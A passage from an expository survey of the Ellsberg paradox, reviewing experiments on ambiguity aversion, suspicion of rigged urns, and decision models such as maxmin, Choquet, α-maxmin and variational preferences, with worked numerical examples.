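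l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries in 2011 and 2012. Each urn held eight balls. In the transparent urn the balls carried the numbers 1 to 8. In the opaque one each ball also had a number from 1 to 8, but some numbers might be missing and others might appear several times. The students stated certainty equivalents for bets on between one and seven of the eight numbers, with prizes and losses of up to 20 euros, adjusted for local prices. No bet covered exactly four numbers, so the experiment has no exact counterpart of Ellsberg's even chance, but several of the bets come close to it.

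For gains, the students were ambiguity averse on average in every country. A few economic characteristics of the countries explained much of the difference between them, but the best model explained only 3 per cent of the variation between individuals. Models of this kind also explained only 10 to 19 per cent of the variation in the same student's ambiguity aversion from one bet to another, compared with around 75 per cent for the equivalent variation when the chances are known. l'Haridon and colleagues treat much of the rest as noise, and note that calculating each premium from two certainty equivalents may have added to it. An average preference for known chances therefore seems widespread, but a person's premium for one bet is a poor guide to their next choice.

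### When insufficient reason fits better

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, expected to find strong ambiguity aversion and to study which rule best described it. They replaced the three-colour urn with decks of red, black and white cards. Subjects knew how many cards were red but not how the rest divided between black and white. In one comparison they chose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and in another between "black or white" and "red or white".

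For each comparison, the researchers varied the share of red cards to find the share at which a subject was indifferent. This share is r₁ for the comparison of red with black and r₂ for the other. White cards correspond to the yellow balls in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, so a person who follows the sure-thing principle has r₁ = r₂. If she also treats black and white as equally likely, as the principle of insufficient reason implies, both shares are one third.

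An ambiguity-averse person prefers red to black even when somewhat fewer than a third of the cards are red, so her r₁ is below one third. She also prefers "black or white" to "red or white" when red cards are somewhat more common than that, so her r₂ is above one third. Suppose she scores each bet by its best and worst possible chance of winning, with a weight of ¼ on the best and ¾ on the worst. This is Hurwicz's rule, which the previous section applied to payoffs, applied to chances instead. If the share of red is R, the chance of black lies between 0 and 1 − R, so she is indifferent between red and black when

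R = ¼ × (1 − R),

which gives r₁ = 0.2. The chance of "red or white" lies between R and 1, while "black or white" has a known chance of 1 − R. She is indifferent between these two when

1 − R = ¾ × R + ¼,

which gives r₂ = 0.43.

Binmore and colleagues had subjects at laboratories at Harvard and University College London make 24 choices each, and paid them for two. Three choices were enough to place r₁ or r₂ in one of eight intervals. The principle of insufficient reason predicted the results much better than its rivals, and the data clearly rejected the version of Hurwicz's rule with substantial pessimism. Many observations fitted the sure-thing principle if the researchers allowed for one careless answer. The share of all observations that fitted ambiguity aversion but not the sure-thing principle was no larger than random answers would have produced. Among the people who were not close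 to neutral, however, ambiguity aversion did better than chance in two of the three versions of the experiment. The researchers concluded that ambiguity aversion exists but is a secondary phenomenon.

The experimenters showed subjects how they prepared the decks, which may have reduced suspicion and therefore aversion. The results also changed significantly between the Harvard version, which described bets as "not red" or "not black", and a later London version, which named the two winning colours. The wording and the subjects changed at the same time, so either could be responsible.

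In their survey, Oechssler and Roomets put this experiment's share of ambiguity-averse subjects at 45 to 64 per cent, close to the average. The two readings probably differ because of subjects near one third. A subject with r₁ just below a third and r₂ just above it is ambiguity averse if any gap between the two counts. Binmore and colleagues would say she follows the principle of insufficient reason, because they allow r₁ and r₂ to be anywhere from 2/7 to 3/8. As with Kocher and colleagues' list, many people slightly prefer the known bet, and the reported share of ambiguity-averse subjects depends on whether a slight preference counts.

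### Unlikely gains and losses

In 2011 Ellsberg suggested that experiments may have found so much ambiguity aversion because they had mostly copied his examples, which offer a moderate chance of a gain. Dimmock and colleagues tested low and high chances on the same panel, using boxes with balls of ten colours. In one question, only purple won, so the known box gave a 10 per cent chance of winning. In another, every colour except purple won, so the known box gave a 90 per cent chance. The unknown box again held 100 balls in an undisclosed mix.

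Most people preferred the unknown box when winning was unlikely. The table compares their answers with the matching probabilities implied by the model Dimmock and colleagues fitted to the whole panel.

| Winning colours | Known chance | Matching probability in the model | Most common preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Unknown box (60 per cent) |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Known box (52 per cent) |
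| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Known box (58 per cent) |

For these bets, the model comes down to the rule in Ellsberg's thesis, with a confidence of ρ = 0.6 in the estimate, an optimism of α = 0.44, a best value of 1 and a worst value of 0. With one winning colour in ten, the score is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.236.

The same two numbers produce all three rows, so a person's attitude to ambiguity doesn't have to change from one question to the next. When one colour in ten wins, the known box holds 10 winning balls, while the unknown box may hold as few as 0 or as many as 100. The best case adds 90 winning balls and the worst removes 10, so someone who gives the best case nearly as much weight as the worst will prefer the unknown box. When nine colours win, the best case adds only 10 and the worst removes 90, so the same person will prefer the known box.

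Ellsberg's 1961 rule, which ignores the best case, can never favour the unknown box, so it cannot produce the first row. The answers to the even-chance question alone would not have shown this.

Kocher and colleagues also varied the chance of winning. In some treatments, they replaced the 20-euro prize with a 20-euro loss, which subjects paid out of 20 euros they had received at the start. Each subject saw only one kind of bet. The last column of the table leaves out everyone whose answers to the list were consistent with neutrality, so each figure is based on only 17 to 26 people.

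| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, all subjects | Chose the unknown bag, clearly non-neutral subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Win 20 euros, chance 1/2 | 39% | 15% |
| Win 20 euros, chance 1/10 | 58% | 71% |
| Lose 20 euros, chance 1/2 | 48% | 65% |
| Lose 20 euros, chance 1/10 | 63% | 28% |

Subjects as a whole were ambiguity averse only for an even chance of a gain. They were close to neutral for an even chance of a loss and leaned towards the unknown bag for unlikely gains and losses, though for unlikely gains the lean was statistically significant only in the list. Subjects who were clearly not neutral followed a more regular pattern, avoiding ambiguity for even chances of a gain and unlikely losses, and seeking it for unlikely gains and even chances of a loss. The two sets of results conflict for unlikely losses, so the evidence on those is weak.

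Three further treatments mixed gains and losses. For an even chance of winning or losing 10 euros, 66 per cent of the subjects took the known bag, about as strong a preference as for the pure gain. Aversion is therefore not quite confined to Ellsberg's own kind of bet, although the study's title might suggest that it is. But most subjects were again close to neutral in the list that followed.

Dimmock and colleagues also asked about losses, though only hypothetical ones, and found that the aversion seen for gains tended to become ambiguity seeking for losses. Among the students in 30 countries, l'Haridon and colleagues found that aversion varied with the chance of winning and was much weaker for losses than for gains, but they found little outright ambiguity seeking, either for losses or for small chances. They elicited certainty equivalents while the other two studies used matching probabilities,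 which may account for some of the difference. In all three studies, the preference for known chances was weaker for losses than for gains. A model that makes everyone equally averse to every kind of ambiguity can fit the original four bets but not these results.

### Studies from 2026

Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, found Ellsberg's pattern in only 6.4 per cent of subjects. They used a hypothetical three-colour urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Instead of betting, 209 Canadian undergraduates wrote down how strongly they would disbelieve that the ball was red, black, "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", with zero meaning no disbelief and higher numbers meaning more. The 6.4 per cent disbelieved red less than black, and "black or yellow" less than "red or yellow". About 41 per cent gave red and black the same number and also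 gave the two combinations the same number.

A second experiment asked 290 other students for degrees of disbelief and then for hypothetical bets on the same urn. Only 8.6 per cent showed the pattern in their degrees of disbelief, but 49 per cent showed it in their first pair of bets, which is typical of an Ellsberg experiment. The two kinds of answer were almost uncorrelated. Students could repeat each bet over four rounds, which let them express indifference by splitting their choices equally. Go and Anderson report that the share showing the pattern fell to 1.4 per cent when the four rounds were combined, but this is hard to reconcile with their observation that a large proportion of students never changed their bets.

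Go and Anderson suggest that ambiguity aversion may be an artefact of how experimenters ask the question. Their results can also be read differently, because Ellsberg claimed only that people would rather bet on a known red ball than an unknown one, not that they think it more likely. Someone who finds red and black equally believable but still bets on red because she knows its chances fits his description. On this reading, the low figures for disbelief are evidence about what people believe and barely change the usual estimates of how they bet.

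*An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,486 decisions by Czech participants, recorded under 246 adult identities. Their version of Ellsberg's urn held 15 balls, 5 red and 10 yellow or black in an unknown mix, and they also used several urns with six colours. Participants chose a colour and named the largest stake they would pay to enter a draw for a prize, usually 100 Czech crowns in the laboratory. Higher stakes gave a better chance of taking part, which gave people a reason to bid strategically, so the stakes only roughly measure how much they valued the bets. The researchers published the data for others to analyse and did not calculate the share of participants who were ambiguity-averse. Some people took part up to four times, so the data should help show how stable their choices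 are.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models the two-urn choice, with 50 balls in each urn. Most of the small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1 and Olmo3-7B) chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. The Instruct version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, which made it appear neutral. All the bets were on red, so the models could also have chosen the known urn because they assumed the unknown urn held few red balls.

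## Do subjects treat the two colours alike? Suspicion and the choice of colour

Most of the counts in the previous section depend on what subjects believed about the mix in the unknown urn. The expected-utility maximiser from the first section, for example, thinks that only 40 of the 100 balls are red. With square-root utility, she values unknown red at 16 dollars and known red at 25, just as the ambiguity-averse person did. They differ only on black, because she values unknown black at 36 dollars and the ambiguity-averse person still values it at 16. An experimenter who asks only about red therefore needs evidence of colour symmetry.

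Suspicion can be harder to rule out than a belief that red is scarce. Experimenters usually pay the prizes, so a subject may think they have arranged for her to lose whichever colour she bets on. Suppose she puts the chance of this at one in five, and otherwise thinks the colours equally likely. A bet on red then wins with probability

0.8 × ½ = 0.4,

and so does a bet on black. She is indifferent between the colours, values each unknown bet at 16 dollars and shows the standard pattern, yet she too is maximising expected utility. Her two probabilities need not add up to 1, because each describes what would happen after a different choice. The statistician Joseph Kadane argued in 1992 that suspicion of a dishonest procedure could explain Ellsberg's choices. To exclude it, subjects must also believe that the draw does not depend on which bet they take.

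Ellsberg saw the problem and, in his thesis, asked readers to imagine that the person offering the bets had not decided the mix and knew no more about it than they did. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, write that they know of no experiment that fully meets these conditions. Experimenters who fill the urn themselves clearly violate these conditions.

### What each safeguard rules out

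The most common safeguard is to let the subject name the winning colour. If she gives red probability p, either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so at least one of the two unknown bets is as good as a known bet. The subject who believes the unknown urn holds 40 red balls would name black and bet on that urn. If a subject names her colour and still strictly prefers the known urn, no single probability for red explains her choice, even if she does not treat the colours alike.

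*Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) points out that subjects may still suspect the experimenter of knowing which colour most people pick and putting fewer balls of it in the urn. But a subject who thinks this can name the less popular colour. She has a reason to avoid both colours only if she thinks the experimenter can foresee her own choice or interfere after she has made it.

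Letting subjects choose the colour can also hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose a subject thinks black has a 60 per cent chance but, because she dislikes the ambiguity, bets as though it had a 50 per cent chance. She chooses black and appears neutral towards ambiguity. Experiments can understate ambiguity aversion if they let subjects choose the colour, and overstate it if they fix the colour.

Besides asking about both colours, experimenters can test colour symmetry directly by offering a choice between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, with a slightly larger prize first on one colour and then on the other. A subject who chooses the bet with the larger prize both times must think the colours about equally likely. Neither method identifies a subject who expects to lose whichever colour she picks, because she treats the colours alike.

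Suppose a bet on the unknown urn pays a small bonus, say 101 dollars instead of the 100 paid on the known urn. An expected-utility maximiser who can choose her colour must then strictly prefer a bet on the unknown urn, so she can no longer choose the known urn out of indifference. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, gives the same argument for the three-colour urn. The bonus does not remove suspicion, and an unexplained extra dollar might arouse some.

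The remaining safeguards change who fills the urn. Oechssler and Roomets rolled balls down a sloping box into which volunteers had hammered nails without knowing its purpose, and where the balls landed determined the mix. They found about as much aversion to this urn as to an ordinary unknown one. Chen objects that Oechssler and Roomets told subjects the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have discouraged them from choosing it. Other researchers have used a bingo blower, a transparent machine that tosses the balls about so that nobody can steer the draw, but somebody still has to choose the balls that go in. In another experiment, blindfolded subjects filled the unknown urn themselves from a box of 50 red and 50 black chips. This removes the suspicion, but perhaps also the ambiguity, because anyone can work out the chances. Jianying Qiu and Utz Weitzel had the four-year-old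 son of one of them fill the urn.

### Subjects who choose their own colour

Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, suspected that much of the usual aversion came from fixing the colour subjects bet on. They showed 272 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, six envelopes, each holding 36 coloured slips (*Ambiguity Attitudes*, 2012 working paper). Students knew the number of red slips, which rose from 9 in the first envelope to 14 in the last, but not how the rest were split between green and blue. For each envelope, they could bet on any of the three colours, and they could win 10 dollars on one envelope drawn at random.

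With 12 red slips, a student who thinks green and blue are equally common expects 12 of each. The researchers called students averse if they began betting on red at 11 slips or fewer and stayed with it, and neutral if they avoided red up to 11 slips but bet on it at 13 and 14. They called students seeking if they still avoided red at 13, and incoherent if they followed any other pattern, such as betting on red at 10 slips but not at 13.

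They then tested 132 other students with the colour fixed. These students chose between red and blue for bags with 11, 12 and 13 red chips out of 36, and afterwards between red and green.

| Attitude | Free choice of colour | Red or blue only | Same attitude for blue and for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 8% | 23% | 19% |
| Neutral | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Seeking | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Incoherent or inconsistent | 20% | 19% | 36% |

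Charness and colleagues conclude that suspicion may account for much of what others have interpreted as ambiguity aversion. The fall from 23 to 8 per cent exaggerates the effect, however, because a careless student answering at random would look averse one time in eight in three choices between red and blue, but only about one time in a hundred in six choices among three colours. The 19 per cent who were averse for both blue and green are a fairer comparison with the 8 per cent, since random answers would rarely produce that result.

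That 19 per cent is also evidence against the simplest kind of suspicion. Of the 31 students who were averse when choosing between red and blue, 25 were averse again when choosing between red and green. They can't all have thought blue was scarce, unless they believed that the experimenters had made the colour on offer scarce in each round.

The 8 per cent is probably too low, because a student who guessed that green was common would bet on green even if she disliked not knowing, and the researchers would call her neutral or seeking. Most of the 22 averse students preferred red strongly enough to bet on it when the envelope held only 9 red slips and green and blue averaged 13.5 each.

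In a second stage, the students discussed their bets in pairs and chose again. In some pairs, each student earned an extra 1.25 dollars if they won after making identical choices in all six rows. Neutral students persuaded seeking and incoherent partners more often than those partners persuaded them. But when neutral students were paired with averse ones, 9 averse students became neutral and 10 neutral students became averse. If aversion were only a misunderstanding, as Harry Roberts believed, these discussions should have made more averse students neutral than neutral students averse.

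### A game against the person who fills the urn

Dominiak and Duersch treat their experimental task as a game between the bettor and whoever fills the urn, an idea the statistician Hans Schneeweiss proposed in 1968. They look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

In the two-colour version, the bettor picks an urn for a bet on red and an urn for a bet on black, and each bet has its own draw. Suppose the filler pays the prizes and wants to pay as little as possible. If the bettor takes known red and unknown black, the filler will leave out the black balls. The bettor would then do better with unknown red and known black, but the filler would then leave out the red balls instead. There is an equilibrium only if the unknown urn is half red and half black and the bettor takes either both known bets or both unknown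 bets. If the filler dislikes risk, taking both unknown bets is no longer an equilibrium, because the filler would switch to an urn of a single colour, which guarantees a payment of exactly one prize. The only equilibrium is then the one in which the bettor takes both known bets.

The reasoning is neat, but it explains less than the standard pattern. The filler cannot make both colours scarce at once. If a share p of the balls is red, the two unknown bets together win

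p + (1 − p) = 1

prize on average, as many as the two known bets. In the equilibrium the unknown urn is half red, so the bettor is indifferent between all her options. She may take the known bets, but she has no reason to pay anything extra for them. The game therefore doesn't explain an ambiguity premium, or why many of Ellsberg's respondents preferred a known urn with only 49 winning balls. Against a single fixed colour, by contrast, a hostile filler can simply leave that colour out, and the known bet is strictly better.

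If the filler is friendly and gains when the bettor wins, the game has two further equilibria, which both players prefer. In one, the filler uses only black balls, and the bettor bets on black from the unknown urn and red from the known urn. She then wins 1.5 prizes on average instead of 1. In the other, the colours are swapped.

The Heidelberg experiment used the three-colour urn, for which the theory makes similar predictions. Each urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow. In two of the three treatments, one student (the filler) chose how many of the 20 were black, and another (the bettor) made Ellsberg's two choices, each with a prize of 4 euros. The filler earned whatever the bettor won in the benevolent treatment, and 12 euros minus the bettor's winnings in the malevolent treatment. In the standard treatment, the experimenters filled the urn and did not explain how.

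Among the 104 bettors, 22.6 per cent of those in the benevolent treatment took the known bet both times, compared with 48.5 per cent in the malevolent treatment and 57.5 per cent in the standard one. The benevolent share was significantly lower than each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. With a benevolent filler, most bettors backed the same colour in both choices. Fillers also tried to coordinate, and were significantly more likely to use only one colour when they shared the bettor's winnings. They mostly failed because some pairs chose different colours.

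Dominiak and Duersch argue that models of ambiguity aversion cannot explain the difference, because bettors had the same information about the urn in every treatment. Their argument assumes that knowing the filler's motives should not affect what a bettor believes about the mix. But a bettor with a friendly filler has good reason to expect an urn of one colour and can try to guess which. Most models of ambiguity aversion allow beliefs to depend on evidence of this kind, without specifying how.

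They also conclude that people in standard experiments see the experimenter as an opponent. The similar results in the standard and malevolent treatments are consistent with this, but with only 40 and 33 bettors, the similarity is weak evidence that the two situations are the same. The benevolent treatment isn't a clean test of suspicion either, because it replaces an opponent with an ally. The natural comparison is someone who fills the urn and doesn't care who wins. Even in the malevolent treatment, 45.5 per cent of bettors backed one colour, which is not part of any equilibrium without randomisation. The published version, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (2019), makes the more cautious claim that at least a quarter of subjects treat the task as a game and the rest behave as models of ambiguity predict.

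### Taking away the experimenter's advantage

A subject may trust the experimenter completely and still dislike betting with someone who knows more than she does. Chen compares this to buying a used car, where the buyer has reason to be wary because the seller knows the car's faults. Avoiding such deals is a sensible habit, but people may carry it into the laboratory, where it doesn't help them. Chen and Schonger's 2016 working paper, since replaced by Chen's 2024 article, introduced an experiment designed to remove the experimenter's advantage in knowledge.

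In the main version, each participant in Zurich picked one of two symbols, such as arrows pointing down-left and down-right. A participant's unknown urn contained the symbols that everyone else in the session had picked, so nobody knew the mix when placing bets. Participants then bet on one side of a fair coin or on one of the two symbols, for a prize of 4 euros. Across the five sessions reported in the appendix to Chen's paper, between 50 and 68 per cent of participants bet on a symbol, or about 60 per cent of the 146 people overall. In an earlier version with 418 people, the outcome was whichever symbol most of the other participants had picked, and more people bet on the symbols than on the coin in 14 of 16 sessions.

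Chen's experiment shows that people don't automatically avoid an urn of unknown composition. Chen also concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent, but the experiment's lack of colour symmetry makes this doubtful. Although the design took away the experimenter's advantage, it gave participants some information of their own. In every session of the main version, one symbol was more popular, with between 57 and 70 per cent of the choices. Participants could try to guess which, and those who bet on the urn tended to think that their symbol was common. A mildly averse person who believed that 60 per cent of the others had picked the down-right arrow could reasonably prefer betting on it to betting on the coin. Chen acknowledges this possibility.

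About 40 per cent of participants bet on the coin. The coin and the urn paid the same prize, so indifferent participants could have chosen either, and the experiment cannot show how many of those who chose the coin were averse to ambiguity. The bonus from Chen's own thought experiment would have separated the averse participants from the indifferent ones.

### Four ways of filling the urn

Li and colleagues surveyed 69 experiments from the previous decade and found that in most of them the experimenter chose the mix of colours and did not disclose it. To compare methods directly, they then tested 233 students at Nijmegen and Utrecht, each with one of four methods. Either an experimenter filled the urns, two randomly chosen students filled them and left before hearing about the bets, random numbers from envelopes determined the mix, or the decimals of current temperatures in foreign cities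 did.

All the students named their winning colour first and could inspect the urns afterwards. They worked through lists of choices for a prize of 15 euros, from which the researchers calculated their matching probabilities. The averages can be calculated from the differences that Li and colleagues report.

| What decided the mix | 1 winning colour of 10 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
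| Other students | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Random numbers | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Temperatures | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Overall aversion did not differ significantly between the methods. For an even chance, the experimenter's urn did worst, as expected if students were suspicious, but the gap is small. The list rose in steps of three chips, so a neutral student would score 0.485 or 0.515 depending on how she broke the tie, and most of the averages are close to that range. With about 58 students per method, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Everyone had also named a colour, which is a safeguard against suspicion, so the experiment measured only the suspicion that remained.

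However, according to Chen, an experiment by Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker found no ambiguity aversion when fellow subjects filled the urn.

### How much suspicion could explain

Suspicion probably explains a substantial part of the aversion in experiments that fix the winning colour and have the experimenter fill the urn. Judging from Charness and colleagues' figures, it could explain as much as half, though their two versions differ in too many ways for a firm estimate. Suspicion is a poorer explanation of the preference for the known urn that remains when subjects choose the colour. That preference is common but often weak. When Kocher and colleagues let subjects pick their winning colour, a majority still took the known bag, but most would not have given up many winning chips for it.

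Choices about bets that are unlikely to win are also hard to explain by suspicion. Most of the American panel preferred the unknown box when one colour in ten won, even though the researchers had chosen the winning colour. Subjects who feared a stacked urn should have avoided the unknown one whatever the odds. Li and colleagues' students also valued the unknown urn far above its neutral chance of 0.1. They valued it no less when the experimenter had filled it than when other students had. Suspicion may still have lowered these values, but something else must have outweighed it.

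People also prefer known chances when a rigged urn could not hurt them. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), an experiment with 708 Americans, 55 per cent preferred a bet with known chances to an ambiguous one that always had a higher chance of winning.

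## Gilboa and Schmeidler's proposal: judging a bet by a set of probabilities

Many people still prefer the known urn when they can choose their own colour and have little reason to suspect a trick. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an influential explanation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with Ellsberg's two urns and suggest that the person has too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one probability for red. She therefore considers a set of priors. Because she dislikes uncertainty, she values each bet at its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. The article appeared in a journal in 1989, and economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. For a bet on the unknown urn, the value is

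the minimum, over all p in C, of p × u(payoff on red) + (1 − p) × u(payoff on black),

where C is the set of chances of red that she considers.

Suppose C runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and let u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0 as before. The lowest chance of red is 0.3, and the lowest chance of black is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so both unknown bets are worth 0.3. The known bets are worth 0.5 under every prior, so she prefers them, which is the standard pattern.

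Swapping the two colours turns a chance p of red into 1 − p. Colour symmetry in the model means that this swap leaves the set of chances unchanged, as it does for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. A person who considered chances of red from 0.3 to 0.6 would value a bet on red from the unknown urn at 0.3 and a bet on black at 0.4. She would still prefer the known urn for either colour, because her set includes chances both below and above one half, but in the unknown urn she would rather bet on black than on red.

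Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Ellsberg's 1961 rule is in effect a special case of maxmin. Giving some weight to a best estimate and the rest to the worst case is the same as applying maxmin to a set of probabilities closer to the estimate. If the best estimate is 1/2, its weight is 3/4 and any mix of colours is possible, that set runs from 0.375 to 0.625. Gilboa and Schmeidler added a set of axioms.

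### The axioms

Their axioms use a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. In this setting, a bet is called an act, and it assigns a lottery with known chances to each state of the world. Anscombe and Aumann compared the uncertain state to a horse race and the lottery to a roulette wheel. For the urns, the states are the two colours that might be drawn from the unknown urn, and each act gives a chance of winning 100 dollars in each state.

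| Act | Chance of winning if the unknown ball is red | Chance of winning if it is black |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown red | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown black | 0 | 1 |
| Known bet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half unknown red, half unknown black | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half known bet, half unknown black | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The last two acts are mixtures, which average the chances state by state. Anscombe and Aumann used the independence axiom to derive subjective expected utility. The axiom requires that a person who prefers one act to another keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act.

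The standard pattern breaks this axiom. The person prefers the known bet to unknown red. If she mixes both half and half with unknown black, independence requires her to prefer the act in the last row to the act above it, which is identical to the known bet. She also prefers the known bet to unknown black. If she mixes both half and half with the known bet, independence requires her to prefer the known bet to the act in the last row, which contradicts the first requirement.

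Gilboa and Schmeidler objected that the independence axiom does not allow for hedging. The chance of winning a bet on red or a bet on black from the unknown urn depends on the proportion of each colour, but a half-and-half mixture of the two bets has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the proportion. For the person who considers chances from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet alone is worth 0.3 and the mixture is worth 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced independence with two other axioms.

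Certainty independence applies the mixing rule only when the third act gives the same lottery in every state, as the known bet does. Such an act cannot hedge anything, and Gilboa and Schmeidler also thought people would find these mixtures easier to picture. Under this axiom, the person must still prefer the known bet to the act in the last row. The argument in the other direction fails because it mixes in unknown black.

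Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that if a person is indifferent between two acts, she finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. She may strictly prefer the mixture because it is a hedge.

The remaining axioms are more familiar. She ranks all acts consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, she likes one act at least as much as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and she isn't indifferent between all acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person meets all the axioms exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and her preferences determine it uniquely.

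Their proof also shows how to construct the set. For each act, they find a prior that gives that act exactly the value the person puts on it, and gives every other act at least the value the person puts on that other act. In the example, the prior for unknown red gives red a 0.3 chance, and the prior for unknown black gives red a 0.7 chance. The set consists of these priors and all the priors between them.

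Anscombe and Aumann also assumed, in setting up the framework, that a person doesn't care whether the wheel turns before or after the race. Someone who does care may see no hedge in Raiffa's suggestion of tossing a coin before the draw to choose a colour.

### Weights that do not add up to one

Schmeidler had already found another way to relax independence, which he called expected utility without additivity and published in 1989. The model is now known as Choquet expected utility. The person has one measure of how much weight each event deserves, called a capacity, but the weights of separate events need not add up as probabilities do. Suppose she gives red a weight of 0.4, black 0.4, and "red or black" 1. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn is then worth

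0.4 × u(100) + 0.6 × u(0) = 0.4,

while the known bets are worth 0.5.

The weights on the two colours add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2. Machina and Siniscalchi describe such a remainder as probability that the person does not know how to allocate. It counts towards winning only if the bet wins on both colours, so when she bets on one colour, she adds it to the weight of the other. Fellner's slanted probabilities also added up to less than 1, but Schmeidler's formula specifies what happens to the remainder.

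The Choquet formula gives the best payoff the weight of its own event, and gives each lower payoff the amount by which the total weight rises when its event is added. Take a bet that pays 100 dollars on red and 99 on black, where each colour has a weight of 0.4. Red counts for 0.4 and black for 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so with square-root utility the bet is worth just over 99 dollars. If each payoff's utility were instead multiplied by the weight of its own colour, the bet would have a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.95 = 7.98. The person would then give up a bet that pays at least 99 dollars for a sure 64, which has a utility of 8.

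For two colours, this person makes the same choices as a maxmin person whose chances of red range from 0.4 to 0.6. These are exactly the priors that give each colour at least its weight of 0.4. The two models agree whenever the capacity is convex, which for two colours means the colours' weights add up to no more than 1. With more colours the models can differ, since a set of priors need not correspond to any capacity. The Choquet model also covers people who like ambiguity. If each colour has a weight of 0.55, the person prefers the unknown urn when betting on either colour.

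### Adding the best case

Maxmin itself cannot describe people who like ambiguity as long as they treat the colours alike. A model called α-maxmin can, because it scores each act by

α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility.

Here α is the weight on the worst case, whereas in Ellsberg's thesis it was the weight on the best. With chances from 0.3 to 0.7 and α = 0.6, either unknown bet is worth

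0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

If α is 0.4, each unknown bet is worth 0.54 and the person prefers the unknown urn. If α is one half, she is indifferent between the urns, no matter how wide her set is. The set is symmetric in all three cases, so she never cares which colour she bets on. The rule in Ellsberg's thesis is α-maxmin applied to a set closer to the best estimate, just as the 1961 rule is maxmin applied to such a set.

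For a long time the model had no set of axioms behind it like the one Gilboa and Schmeidler had given maxmin. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci published axioms for it in 2004, but other economists later showed that the axioms can hold only when α is 0 or 1. In 2013 Machina and Siniscalchi still wrote that no general behavioural characterisation was available.

### Penalties for unlikely priors

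A maxmin person takes a 0.3 chance of red fully into account but ignores a 0.29 chance completely. Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace this sharp boundary with a penalty. The person considers every prior and adds a penalty to the bet's expected utility under that prior, with larger penalties for priors she finds less plausible. She values the bet at the lowest total.

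Suppose the penalty for a chance p of red is 2(p − ½)². It is the same for p and 1 − p, so the model treats the colours alike. Unknown red is worth the minimum of

p + 2(p − ½)².

Lowering p makes the bet worth less but raises the penalty. The total is lowest at p = ¼, where it is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A bet on black from the unknown urn is also worth 0.375, with the minimum at p = ¾. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5 under every prior, so its lowest total is 0.5, at p = ½, where there is no penalty. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

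Variational preferences relax certainty independence, so the size of the prize can matter. If winning has a utility of k instead of 1, unknown red is worth k/2 − k²/8 for any k up to 2. With square-root utility scaled so that 100 dollars has a utility of 1, a prize of 1 dollar has a utility of 0.1. The person then treats an unknown bet like a known chance of 0.4875 when the prize is 1 dollar and 0.375 when it is 100 dollars. The formula describes the person Ellsberg had imagined, who would act on her best estimate for pennies but not when the stakes were important. Under maxmin, the matching probability is the same for every prize.

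The table shows the four examples in dollars, again with square-root utility. The known bet is worth 25 dollars in each.

| Model | Assumption | Value of either unknown bet | Certainty equivalent | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | chances from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | $9.00 | $16.00 |
| Variational | penalty 2(p − ½)² | 0.375 | $14.06 | $10.94 |
| Choquet | weight 0.4 on each colour | 0.4 | $16.00 | $9.00 |
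| α-maxmin | chances from 0.3 to 0.7, α = 0.6 | 0.46 | $21.16 | $3.84 |

### Leaving the bets unranked

Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, also started from a set of priors but gave up the requirement that a person can rank every pair of bets. In his 1986 model, she prefers one bet to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior in her set. If her priors put the chance of red in the unknown urn anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, she can't rank known red and unknown red, because the known bet is better at 0.3 and worse at 0.7. She can't rank unknown red and unknown black either, so she has no preference between the colours. This differs from indifference, because a small bonus on one bet would settle a choice between two bets she found equally good but might not settle a choice between two she can't rank.

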